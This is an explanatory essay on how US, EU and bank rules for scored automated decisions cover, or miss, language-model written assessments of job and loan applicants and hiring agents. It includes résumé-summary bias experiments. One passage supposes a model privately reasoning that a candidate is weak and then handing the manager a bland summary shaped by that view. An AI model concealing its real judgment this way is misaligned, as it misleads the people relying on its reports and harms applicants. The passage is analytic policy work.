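# How Written Judgments and AI Agent Actions Fall Outside Accountability Rules Built for Scores

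## How oversight of scored decisions works

Automated decision systems are computer programs that help organisations decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a public benefit. Most have taken facts about a person and returned a score, which may be a number, a rank or a label, for the organisation to act on. Many of the rules on these systems in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are score-centred, meaning that an organisation's duties start from the score or that regulators use it to measure compliance. Organisations now also use large language models, which can write an assessment of a person in prose, and agents, which use a language model to carry out a series of actions such as finding candidates and emailing them. Several standard methods of oversight need a score or something very like one, and neither a written assessment nor a series of emails is a score.

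### From a résumé to a rejection

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer's software turns her résumé into features, which are facts in a fixed format: four years of payroll experience, no bookkeeping certificate, two employers in three years. A formula combines the features into a score of 0.62. The employer interviews only applicants who score at or above a threshold of 0.70, so it rejects her.

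Real systems work in much the same way. The résumé scorer in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1 to help recruiters find suitable people. Although the score is continuous, the researchers model recruitment as a yes-or-no problem because making the shortlist is what matters to the applicant. For each applicant, the employer has a record of one set of features, one score, one outcome and one date. Regulators, courts and applicants can use these records to compare groups, extract reasons and reopen individual cases.

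### Comparing groups

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome, here an interview. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply for the clerk's job, and 60 men and 45 women get interviews, the selection rates are 60% and 45%. The women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

US agencies set the threshold for a low impact ratio by convention. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and other agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC now plans to rescind them, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", so the employer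 in the example would have to explain the disparity. In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies described the figure as a rule of thumb for keeping enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. The ratio now has other uses as well. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for instance, requires employers to publish it.

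The ratio of selection rates can mislead in either direction. In one example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is only 0.67, but the agencies would not find adverse impact based on four hires alone. In another, a rule against arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, which looks acceptable. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and with a sample that large the agencies would treat the rule as having an adverse impact.

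*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies the comparison to data from pymetrics, a seller of hiring assessments. The selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest of these four rates gives an impact ratio of about 0.90, well above the threshold. The researchers also ran the test separately for each position, which can reveal failures that the average hides.

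None of this strictly requires a number. The Guidelines also cover interviews, work samples and performance reviews, and the agencies look first at the total selection process, for which a list of who applied and who was hired is enough. If the overall ratio is bad, the agencies expect the employer to examine each component separately. A score with a threshold makes that much easier, because anyone can count how many people from each group passed.

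US law recognizes two forms of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and an impact ratio is relevant mainly to the second. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that, for algorithms, lawyers often take this to mean that the characteristic should not be a direct input. Disparate impact is an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups caused by a practice that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended it. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how a disparate impact case proceeds under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The applicant shows the disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice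 is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs. A ratio of 0.75 is therefore not enough to decide a case. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Disparate impact remains in the statute, although President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2025 to abandon the doctrine as far as they could (Bains, *When Machines Discriminate*).

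Disparate impact is an appealing standard for software because an AI system's outcomes are easy to observe, while its intent, if it has any, is not. The Harvard chapter also reports a worry that the "business necessity" defence may be fairly easy to establish. An employer can usually argue that its model predicts something the business legitimately wants, because the developer trained it to do so.

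### Extracting reasons

Lending has the most developed practice. A US lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Lenders usually give these reasons with reason codes, which are short standard statements of a main factor behind the decision, such as a high debt-to-income ratio. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

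A made-up scorecard with a pass mark of 140 shows the method:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Late payments | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| Length of employment | 35 | 32 | −3 |
| Total | 88 | 142 | 54 |

The lender would report the debt-to-income ratio and the late payments. Those two account for 50 of the 54 points between this applicant and a typical applicant who barely qualified, and the four shortfalls together account for the entire gap. Because the score is a sum, the lender can take the explanation directly from the calculation that produced the refusal. The same subtraction would work on the payroll clerk's 0.62 if her employer's formula were also a sum. Many machine-learned scores are not sums, so lenders have to estimate each factor's contribution,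 for instance by changing one input at a time and recording how much the score changes.

The applicant gets little explanation. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, and need not explain how or why the factor counted against them. The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help. But it requires the reasons to be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if it seems odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

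### Reopening a case

The payroll clerk's rejection happened on a specific day, at one step, using one set of data. Suppose she complains, and a reviewer finds that the software read "14 years" on her résumé as "4 years". The reviewer can correct the number and run the formula again. If the new score is 0.74, the rejection was a mistake and the employer can offer her the interview.

Identifying the step that decided an outcome matters even when nobody made an error. Some lenders score an application first and then have a loan officer review it. Under the CFPB's instructions, the reasons these lenders give for a refusal depend on the stage at which the application failed. If it failed on the score, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If it passed and the officer then refused it, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell in a grey band between passing and failing,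 and the officer refused the loan after a further look, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days after the application is complete. These rules assume that someone can identify when the decision happened and what made it.

### What the checks take for granted

Comparing groups, extracting reasons and reopening a case all lean on the same few assumptions about the system.

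Oversight of scored decisions depends partly on the system producing a comparable output for each person. Selection rates are meaningful only if "selected" means the same thing for everyone counted.

Oversight of scored decisions also depends on there being a single step at which the applicant was rejected. Without it, a reviewer has no specific decision to reopen, and a lender does not know which factors to report.

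Finally, oversight of scored decisions relies on a stable function from inputs to output, so that the same features give the same score at any time and for any applicant. Reason codes depend on this stability because the function determines how much each factor contributes. A reviewer who corrects an entry and reruns the formula depends on it too. The Code of Federal Regulations contains a version of this idea: selection procedures "should be administered and scored under standardized conditions" (EEOC, 2024).

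Human decision-makers never met these conditions very well. An interviewer may judge similar candidates differently on different days, and two managers can read the same résumé differently. The law made allowances, for example by letting a lender that relies on a loan officer's judgment give reasons drawn from whatever the officer actually reviewed. Scoring systems, unusually, met all the conditions at once, which made them easier to audit than the people they replaced, whatever their other faults.

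### When a language model writes the assessment

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Current models follow instructions well enough to do office work. If one replaces the employer's scoring formula, it receives the clerk's résumé and the job description and returns a written judgment, which is free text about a person: solid payroll background, no certificate, some question about why she changed employers so soon. A hiring manager reads the judgment and then decides.

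The employer no longer has comparable outputs. The next applicant's paragraph might praise her accuracy and raise doubts about her software skills, and no threshold separates her from the previous applicant. Zollo and colleagues identify this as a basic difficulty with generative systems, whose outputs often do not map onto decisions about who gets what. The employer can still count interviews. But if the women's impact ratio is 0.75, the employer has no pass rate for the written judgments to examine, and can't easily tell whether the model's wording or the manager's reading of it produced the gap.

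A model's output is also less stable than a score. A model usually picks its next word partly at random, and the user can turn the randomness up or down, so the same résumé can get a warm assessment at ten o'clock and a lukewarm one at eleven. Zollo and colleagues showed that changing such settings after a test can change how fairly a system behaves. Many models also write reasoning text on the way to an answer, and it reads like a statement of reasons. Unlike the lender's table of shortfalls, this text isn't calculated by subtraction, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it names the factors that affected the answer.

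How well the old checks fit depends largely on how the employer uses the model. They fit quite well when a language model must answer with a number or a label, and Zollo and colleagues agree that existing discrimination law can apply directly to a model that itself picks the interviewees. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models as hiring managers that had to reply "yes" or "no", with randomness set to zero and hidden reasoning switched off in the models that have it. For the comparison by race alone, each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, and every answer was counted directly. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models scored résumés from 1 to 100. Each job had 41 résumé versions with the same job-relevant content, 40 of them carrying sociocultural markers. All 41 should have tied for the top score, so any group that reached the top less often was losing places on a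 shortlist.

The four-fifths rule can also be applied to language models that score candidates. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports impact ratios on about 10,000 hiring records for language models such as GPT-4o and for Match Score, a purpose-built hiring model whose lowest ratio by race was 0.957. Such tests are informative about an employer that uses its model in the same way, but they are much weaker evidence about one that asks the same model for a three-paragraph assessment and leaves random sampling on.

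### When an agent does the hiring

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Each action is a tool call, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format and other software executes it and returns the result for the model to use in its next step. The trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results.

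Suppose the employer tells an agent to fill the payroll job by Friday. The agent searches 900 profiles for "payroll" and "certified". The profiles include those of everyone who applied. It opens the first 40 results and messages 25 people to offer them interviews on two weekday mornings. After 48 hours it closes the files of those who haven't replied, and on Friday it sends everyone else a polite rejection.

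The clerk has no certificate, so the search terms the agent chose excluded her profile before it had read anything about her, and no step in the process assessed her. Another applicant got as far as the invitation but dropped out because she works mornings. The process no longer has a single moment of decision. The two applicants lost the job at different steps, both before the batch of Friday emails, which is the only step that looks like a decision.

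Withdrawals can also hide a disparity between groups. Under the EEOC's definition, a person who voluntarily withdraws, even informally, no longer counts as an applicant when the employer calculates its selection rates. Someone who stops answering because the times are impossible can look just like someone who lost interest. In the earlier example, suppose that 30 of the 55 women without interviews dropped out because of the times and none of the men did. The women's selection rate rises from 45 in 100 to 45 in 70, or 64%, and a disparity of 0.75 becomes a small advantage for women. The EEOC foresaw part of this problem and wrote that an employer may have to justify standards that discourage one group more than others. But somebody has to notice the discouragement first, which the ratio won't show.

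There is also no stable function to run again, because what the agent does at each step depends on what the earlier steps returned, such as which profiles the database listed first, who had already replied, and which mornings were still free. If a reviewer corrects the clerk's file on Monday and restarts the agent, it will run a different search, over different profiles, with a different calendar. The trace from the first run may hold hundreds of entries, and the clerk's name might appear only in the rejection email.

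## Which outputs the legal definitions cover

Laws on automated decisions define the systems they cover, and an employer that replaces its scoring formula with a language model may unintentionally fall outside a definition. New York City's definition depends mainly on the form of the output, Colorado's on how much the output influences the decision, California's on whether a person actually makes the decision, and the European Union's on the system's purpose. US bank regulators have defined coverage by technology and excluded language models.

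An employer outside these definitions avoids specific duties, such as audits and notices. It is still liable for discrimination, because both the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) preserve existing rights to sue.

### New York City: the form of the output

Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The output must "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretionary decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

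The Council did not define "simplified". In ordinary English, a summary of a résumé is simplified output, so the word could have covered almost anything a model writes about an applicant. But according to the employment law firm Littler (2023), the city's final rules of April 2023 limit simplified output to a prediction or classification, which may take the form of a score, tag, recommendation or ranking.

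The city's examples are still fairly broad. Assigning a skill or trait to a candidate is a form of classification, and advice on whether to interview someone is a recommendation, however long the output is. A model that writes three paragraphs about the payroll clerk and calls her "meticulous" has arguably assigned her a trait.

The rules also cover a tool only if it generates a prediction or classification using a technique in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs, their relative importance or other parameters. Littler points out that a scorecard a person designed by hand is probably outside the law. A language model learned its parameters from data, so its technique seems to qualify. Whether its output counts as a prediction or classification depends on what the employer has it write.

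Under the rules, output substantially assists a decision if the employer uses it as the only criterion, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. In Littler's example, the law likely covers an employer that uses software to rank 100 résumés and rejects the bottom 80 based on the ranking alone. If the employer gives the ranking the same weight as other factors, the law probably doesn't apply.

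An employer can easily give a score a weight, such as 40% of a total, but weight is much harder to apply to a paragraph. A manager who reads that the clerk "changed employers quickly" may then read the résumé with that in mind, and neither she nor an auditor could say how much of her eventual doubt came from the paragraph. The only easy case is the extreme one, in which the manager reads nothing but the paragraph and so uses it as the sole criterion.

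### Colorado: the influence of the output

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the General Assembly's official bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Its term for the systems it regulates is automated decision-making technology, or ADMT.

The basic definition of ADMT is very broad. It covers technology that processes personal data and generates output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output can be a prediction, recommendation, classification, ranking, score "or other information". A paragraph about the payroll clerk is plainly information that assists a decision. If the definition stopped there, a language model that wrote a hiring manager anything about an applicant would be ADMT.

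Two exclusions for summaries narrow this coverage. The first removes from the definition any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". Under the second, using ADMT to summarise information for human review does not count as a consequential decision if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction "or other inference that materially influences" the outcome.

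Employers would much rather rely on the first exclusion, because it has no condition about inferences, but there are good reasons to read it narrowly. If it covered every summarising tool, the second exclusion would be almost redundant, and courts generally avoid reading a clause that way. The word "solely" also suggests that the first exclusion doesn't cover a tool that evaluates people while summarising them. The phrase "used by an individual" fits a recruiter who asks for one summary better than a pipeline that summarises every applicant automatically. The clause's odd ending, "human review of administrative processing", could limit it to clerical work or could be a mistake for "human review *or* administrative processing".

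If neither exclusion applies, a system must still "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a public benefit. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. This test is easier to meet than New York's. An employer that treats a ranking as one of several equally weighted factors is probably not covered by Local Law 144, but would have trouble calling the ranking trivial in Colorado. Colorado's attorney general may issue rules with presumptions, examples and objective indicators of material influence.

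A separate exclusion covers chatbots that converse with consumers, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and that their acceptable use policies forbid such use. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a general chatbot to choose interviewees intends it for such a decision, so the employer would struggle to claim the exclusion even if the chatbot's developer could.

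If the law applies, the organisation that uses the system on people (the "deployer") must notify them, let them correct errors, offer human review and keep records for three years.

### California: the role of the person deciding

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which administers the state's consumer privacy law, finalised its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The final definition covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. It doesn't list specific outputs, so it applies equally to technology that produces a paragraph and technology that produces a score.

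Coverage then depends on the human's role. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. The agency counts a reviewer as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision. Dropping that wording excluded most systems whose output a competent manager weighs against other evidence. The resulting rule resembles Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

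The regulations don't cover the system when a hiring manager reads the model's paragraph, opens the clerk's résumé and forms her own view. If she stops opening résumés when applications pile up, the regulations apply, even though the employer's software hasn't changed. The clerk has no way to know whether the manager opened the résumé.

### The European Union: the purpose of the system

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. "Content" includes prose, so the definition covers written judgments. The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. An annex lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including the recruitment or selection of people.

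Article 6(3) makes exceptions for systems that do not pose a significant risk, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot qualify. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A model that writes up a job applicant's strengths and weaknesses fits that description well.

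The European Commission's *Employment*, a page on its AI Act help site, gives worked examples of how officials apply these tests. A tool that sorts candidates into categories such as "high fit" is high-risk even though recruiters can override it. A background check tool that may output an alert about an unexplained employment gap is also high-risk, and the Commission treats it as profiling. Such an alert is similar to the model's remark that there is "some question" about why the clerk changed employers.

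The Commission exempts a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. It describes this as a narrow procedural task, although it cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. It also exempts a writing assistant that polishes promotion reports, because managers have already made their recommendations and ratings and check the revised text afterwards. The order of work matters here, because a manager who finishes an evaluation and then has a model tidy the English is in a different position from one who edits a model's draft.

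The recruitment examples in the Commission's guidance do not include free-text summaries of candidates. The guidance does not bind the courts, and the high-risk duties for recruitment have not yet begun. The Act set their start date as 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move it to 2 December 2027.

### Four outputs about one applicant

Suppose the payroll clerk's résumé also mentions that she halved the number of payroll errors at her last job. The employer could set up the same language model to produce any of four outputs about her:

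1. A fit score of 72 out of 100.
2. The words "strong hire".
3. A neutral-looking summary: "Four years in payroll. Two employers in the past three years. No bookkeeping certificate." Every statement is true, but the summary omits her achievement.
4. Unranked notes, which copy the facts in each résumé under fixed headings, achievements included, and list applicants in the order they applied.

Suppose too that the hiring manager gives the output more weight than anything else, though she also reads the résumé and is free to disagree. The wording of the laws then points to these results:

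| Output | New York City | Colorado | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 72 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | High-risk |
| "Strong hire" | Covered | Covered | Not covered | High-risk |
| Summary that omits the achievement | Probably not covered | Unsettled | Not covered | Unsettled |
| Unranked notes | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably exempt |

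Coverage depends on how the manager uses the output. If she reads only the output, all four become covered in California. If she gives the output no more weight than the résumé and doesn't use it to override her own judgment, all four, including the score, fall outside New York City's law.

The summary is harder to classify. In New York City, the employer would argue that it contains no prediction and assigns no trait because it only repeats facts from the résumé. That argument is probably right, even though the summary may harm the clerk more than a mediocre score would.

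In Colorado, the result depends on whether omitting a fact counts as an "inference". To summarize a two-page résumé in three sentences, the model had to treat some facts as more relevant to the job than others, and it treated the certificate she lacks as more relevant than the errors she prevented. That looks like a judgment about her. The employer can reasonably reply that every summary leaves things out, so if omission alone were an inference, no summary would qualify for an exclusion that the legislature wrote specifically for summaries.

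A workable middle position would be to measure the summary's effect on managers' decisions. An employer could show some managers the summary as written and others a version that includes the achievement, then compare how often they invite the clerk to interview. A large difference would show that the model's selection of facts influenced the outcome. The statute also requires the selection to be an inference, which the comparison would not strictly show. But an employer with that result would find it awkward to describe its tool as merely presenting information.

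EU law raises a similar problem. The Commission exempted its CV organiser because the system had no material impact on selection, but a summary that leaves out the best line in a résumé may well affect selection materially. The employer would call the summary a preparatory task. A regulator could answer that choosing facts for their relevance to a job evaluates the person and is therefore profiling, so no exception would apply.

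### How much prose the definitions already catch

On one reading, these laws suit language models much better than their lists of scores and rankings suggest. A recommendation can be an ordinary sentence. "I would talk to her before the others" recommends an interview as clearly as "strong hire" does, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept an employer's claim that it doesn't. Colorado's list ends with "other inference", and most evaluative sentences about a person are inferences from facts. The New York rules treat assigning a trait to someone as classification, and many assessments of job applicants assign at least one trait.

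On this reading, the model's original written judgment of the clerk, with its doubt about her job changes, meets the Colorado definition as long as it influences the decision. It has a fair chance of meeting New York's definition and very likely counts as high-risk in the EU. California's regulations are not limited by the form of the output.

This reading is persuasive for prose that openly evaluates someone. It remains uncertain whether the definitions cover prose that steers the reader by selection, order or emphasis while each sentence stays factual. This gap is smaller than if all text were unregulated, but an employer can easily exploit it by keeping the same model and résumés and changing the instruction from "rate this applicant" to "summarise this applicant neutrally".

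A model might write "weak candidate, probably not worth an interview" in its hidden reasoning text and then give the manager a bland summary influenced by that view. Colorado's second exclusion applies only if the system does not "produce" an inference that materially influences the outcome. The statute doesn't specify whether an inference counts if the manager never sees it. The better argument is that it does, because it can shape the summary and through it the decision, but proving that influence would require access to the reasoning text and some reason to trust it.

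Regulators and courts have not settled whether an omission can be an inference, or how to measure a paragraph's weight relative to a résumé's. No Colorado court can have applied the new exclusions to a hiring decision yet, because the act does not cover decisions made before January 2027. Rulings may also be slow to come because only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement.

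In the meantime, employers largely classify their own tools. Littler advises those that rely on the weight test to document that their practice matches their paperwork. An outsider can often tell from the vendor's brochure that a product issues scores, but finding out whether a summariser includes recommendations requires reading many summaries, and applicants rarely see even their own.

### When the output is an action

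The hiring agent from the earlier example searched profiles, sent invitations, closed files and emailed rejections. Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes an "action made about a consumer", and "consumer" includes job applicants, so the law is not limited to systems that produce text for a person to read. But the definition excludes routine scheduling, workflow management and the communication of decisions unless they materially influence who gets the job, and these exclusions closely match the agent's steps.

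That condition should cover the agent's two weekday mornings, which led one applicant to lose her chance. A more worrying exclusion covers "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation", with no condition about influence. Given the rest of the list, the legislature was probably thinking of search engines and online shops. But it left "search" undefined, and the agent eliminated the payroll clerk through a search. An employer could argue that nothing the agent did to her before sending the rejection email was a consequential decision, and the email only communicated a decision.

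New York City's rules apply only to people who have applied for a specific job, so they don't cover the agent's search for new candidates among the 900 profiles. The search arguably classified the applicants in that pool, because it sorted them into those whose profiles were worth opening and those whose profiles were not. But the agent didn't issue a score or recommendation to anyone, and it is unclear whether a list of search results that only the agent used counts as "output" under the law.

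The EU's approach works best here because it classifies the system by its purpose. The Commission treats a tool that searches job boards and CV databases and generates a shortlist as high-risk. It exempts an interview scheduler only if the tool is purely logistical and works from the candidates' own availability. An agent that does both jobs has recruitment as its purpose, so its scheduling function doesn't exempt it. Buying a general-purpose office agent and using it for hiring gives an employer little protection, since the Act can impose a provider's duties on a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use.

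### Bank guidance that leaves language models out

Banks have long had detailed practices for checking models before and after they use them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) updated those practices on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

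SR 26-2 defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". Its main checks are designed for such estimates. In outcomes analysis, for instance, a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the model estimated that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, the bank knows that something is wrong. A three-paragraph credit assessment gives the bank no comparable figure to check.

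The agencies also explicitly exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, in a footnote, on the ground that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion applies whatever the technology produces. The guidance covers a statistical formula that gives a loan applicant a score of 72, but not a language model that gives the same applicant the same score, even though both scores could be checked against repayments in the same way. A bank could therefore take its most testable output outside the guidance by replacing the formula with a language model.

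In the same footnote, the agencies say they expect banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, relies on this point and argues that other rules on what banks do with AI outputs have not changed. That is correct, and a lender that refuses a loan, for example, must still give the applicant reasons. SR 26-2 was also never binding in the usual sense. The agencies wrote that a bank would face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Still, banks do lose something by the exclusion, mostly a shared standard for what a competent check looks like.

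The agencies promised to start filling the gap with a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said they planned to issue it "in the near future". Nearly three months later, on 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

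By June, supervisors had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). But *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

In November the OCC (2026) issued its own framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order, and says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to the older models that SR 26-2 covers. The framework is not limited to quantitative estimates. It suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to it,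 and the degree of human oversight.

This works well for agents. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to "internal drafting assistance". It works less well for written judgments, because a credit assessment that a loan officer reads before refusing someone is also nominally an internal draft. A bank that classified the assessment by its place in the workflow might not treat it as a serious risk, despite its consequences for the applicant. Examiners can question that classification but have little to enforce, since the framework sets no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

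## Testing for group disparities when the output is prose

Calculating an impact ratio requires counting favourable outcomes, but a summary produces no outcome for the applicant until somebody reads it. The ratio therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

Suppose the payroll employer's model summarises the résumés of 100 men and 100 women. One manager reads the summaries and invites 50 men and 45 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. A colleague who cares more about certificates reads the same summaries and invites 40 men and 28 women, for a ratio of 0.70. Both ratios are correct, but each reflects the reader's judgment as well as the summaries.

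### An experiment with résumé summaries

Zollo and colleagues ran an experiment in which a standard quality test missed a possible disparity of this kind. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a social worker's job in the New York area, each for a randomly generated persona with attributes such as age, education level and hobbies, but no race, religion or language. They then made four versions of each résumé, with a stereotypically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name and a matching email address. This produced 1,000 résumés in sets of four, and qualifications could not explain any difference in treatment within a set.

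Five small open models summarised each résumé in two or three sentences. The researchers graded the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much of a reference text's wording reappears in a new text. The reference summaries came from a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. For every model, the four groups' average ROUGE scores were within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B had the highest overall average, so an employer relying on this test might well have chosen it and claimed that no less discriminatory alternative was available.

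Llama-3-70B, in the role of hiring manager, then rated each candidate from 1 to 10 based on the summary, and candidates rated 9 or 10 got an interview. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, the selection rate was about five percentage points higher for white candidates than for Black or Hispanic candidates. The largest gap between groups was under two points when the summaries came from Gemma-2-2B, another of the small models.

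The simulated manager could see the names, so its own bias might have caused the gap. To check, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and added the names only for the manager. The most favoured group then got interviews 38.4% of the time and the least favoured 36.4%. The gap shrank from 5.2 points to 2, which suggests that most of the original gap came from what Llama-2-7B wrote when it knew the names.

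In one example, Qwen2-7B summarized the same résumé under the names John Harris and Diego Hernandez. It called Harris "dedicated and compassionate" and Hernandez just "dedicated", and its summary for Hernandez was about a quarter shorter. Harris got the interview and Hernandez didn't. A person checking the summaries separately would probably approve both, especially since the model wrote that Hernandez had "a proven track record". Hernandez's summary also had the higher ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33, because ROUGE measures overlap with the reference text, not how the words affect a reader.

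The experiment has serious limits. The models were small and are now old, the reader was simulated, and the researchers say they did not intend a faithful simulation of hiring. The counts are also low. With 250 résumés per group, the 5.2-point gap is 13 interviews and the 2-point gap is five. If the groups had been separate samples with selection rates near those in the name-free run, a standard two-rate test of the 5.2-point gap would give a z-value of about 1.2, well short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Reusing the same résumés across groups makes the comparison more sensitive than that. But the models also chose their words partly at random, and chance alone will produce some gap between the best and worst of four groups.

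Zollo and colleagues therefore make a good case that equal ROUGE scores don't guarantee equal treatment, but they provide only weak evidence about how biased any particular model is. Even taken at face value, the disparity might not worry a regulator, because at selection rates like those in the name-free run, a 5.2-point gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule.

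### Measuring the text

The same researchers also tried measures better suited to prose. They used a classifier to score how positive each summary sounded, measured its length, and counted words that suggest emotional intelligence, such as "compassionate" and "caring", or reliability, such as "punctual" and "dependable". They then compared the averages across groups. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, which had larger gaps in interviews, also did poorly on these measures. Gemma-2-2B did better than Llama-2-7B on all of them, so an employer using these measures might have found the less discriminatory alternative. With only five models, though, the match between these measures and the interview gaps could be partly luck.

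Word lists are a crude measure. The emotional intelligence list includes "patient", so a simple count could credit a candidate with emotional intelligence for having kept patient records. The lists also have to change with the job, because being "nurturing" matters little for a payroll clerk.

More seriously, all three measures can miss an omission. The summary of the payroll clerk left out that she had halved payroll errors, but its tone is neutral, its length is normal, and it contains no trait words. If the model left out women's achievements more often than men's and filled the space with other facts, the measures might show no difference.

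Testing the content of the summaries would work better here. The employer could list the main facts in each résumé and record which ones appear in the summary. It might find that the model mentions a measurable achievement for 60% of the men whose résumés include one and 45% of the women whose résumés do. Both rates have clear denominators, and their ratio is 0.75. No law sets a threshold for a ratio of mentions, but the employer would know what to fix.

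Employers can also choose the measures that make them look good. Zollo and colleagues showed how much the choice of test matters in a separate experiment on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions, which the researchers put to four chatbots to see how often the answers about women were toxic. Llama-3-8B came out worst across all the questions but best on those written by Mistral-7B alone. The researchers call it "d-hacking" when someone, perhaps unintentionally, settles on a discrimination test that makes a biased system look fair. An employer with a dozen ways to measure a summary has many chances to do this, so it should choose its measures before it sees any results.

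### Turning text into labels

Another fix is to have a second model label each summary favourable or unfavourable. The employer can then compute an impact ratio as usual. But the labeller will make mistakes, and those mistakes can hide a disparity.

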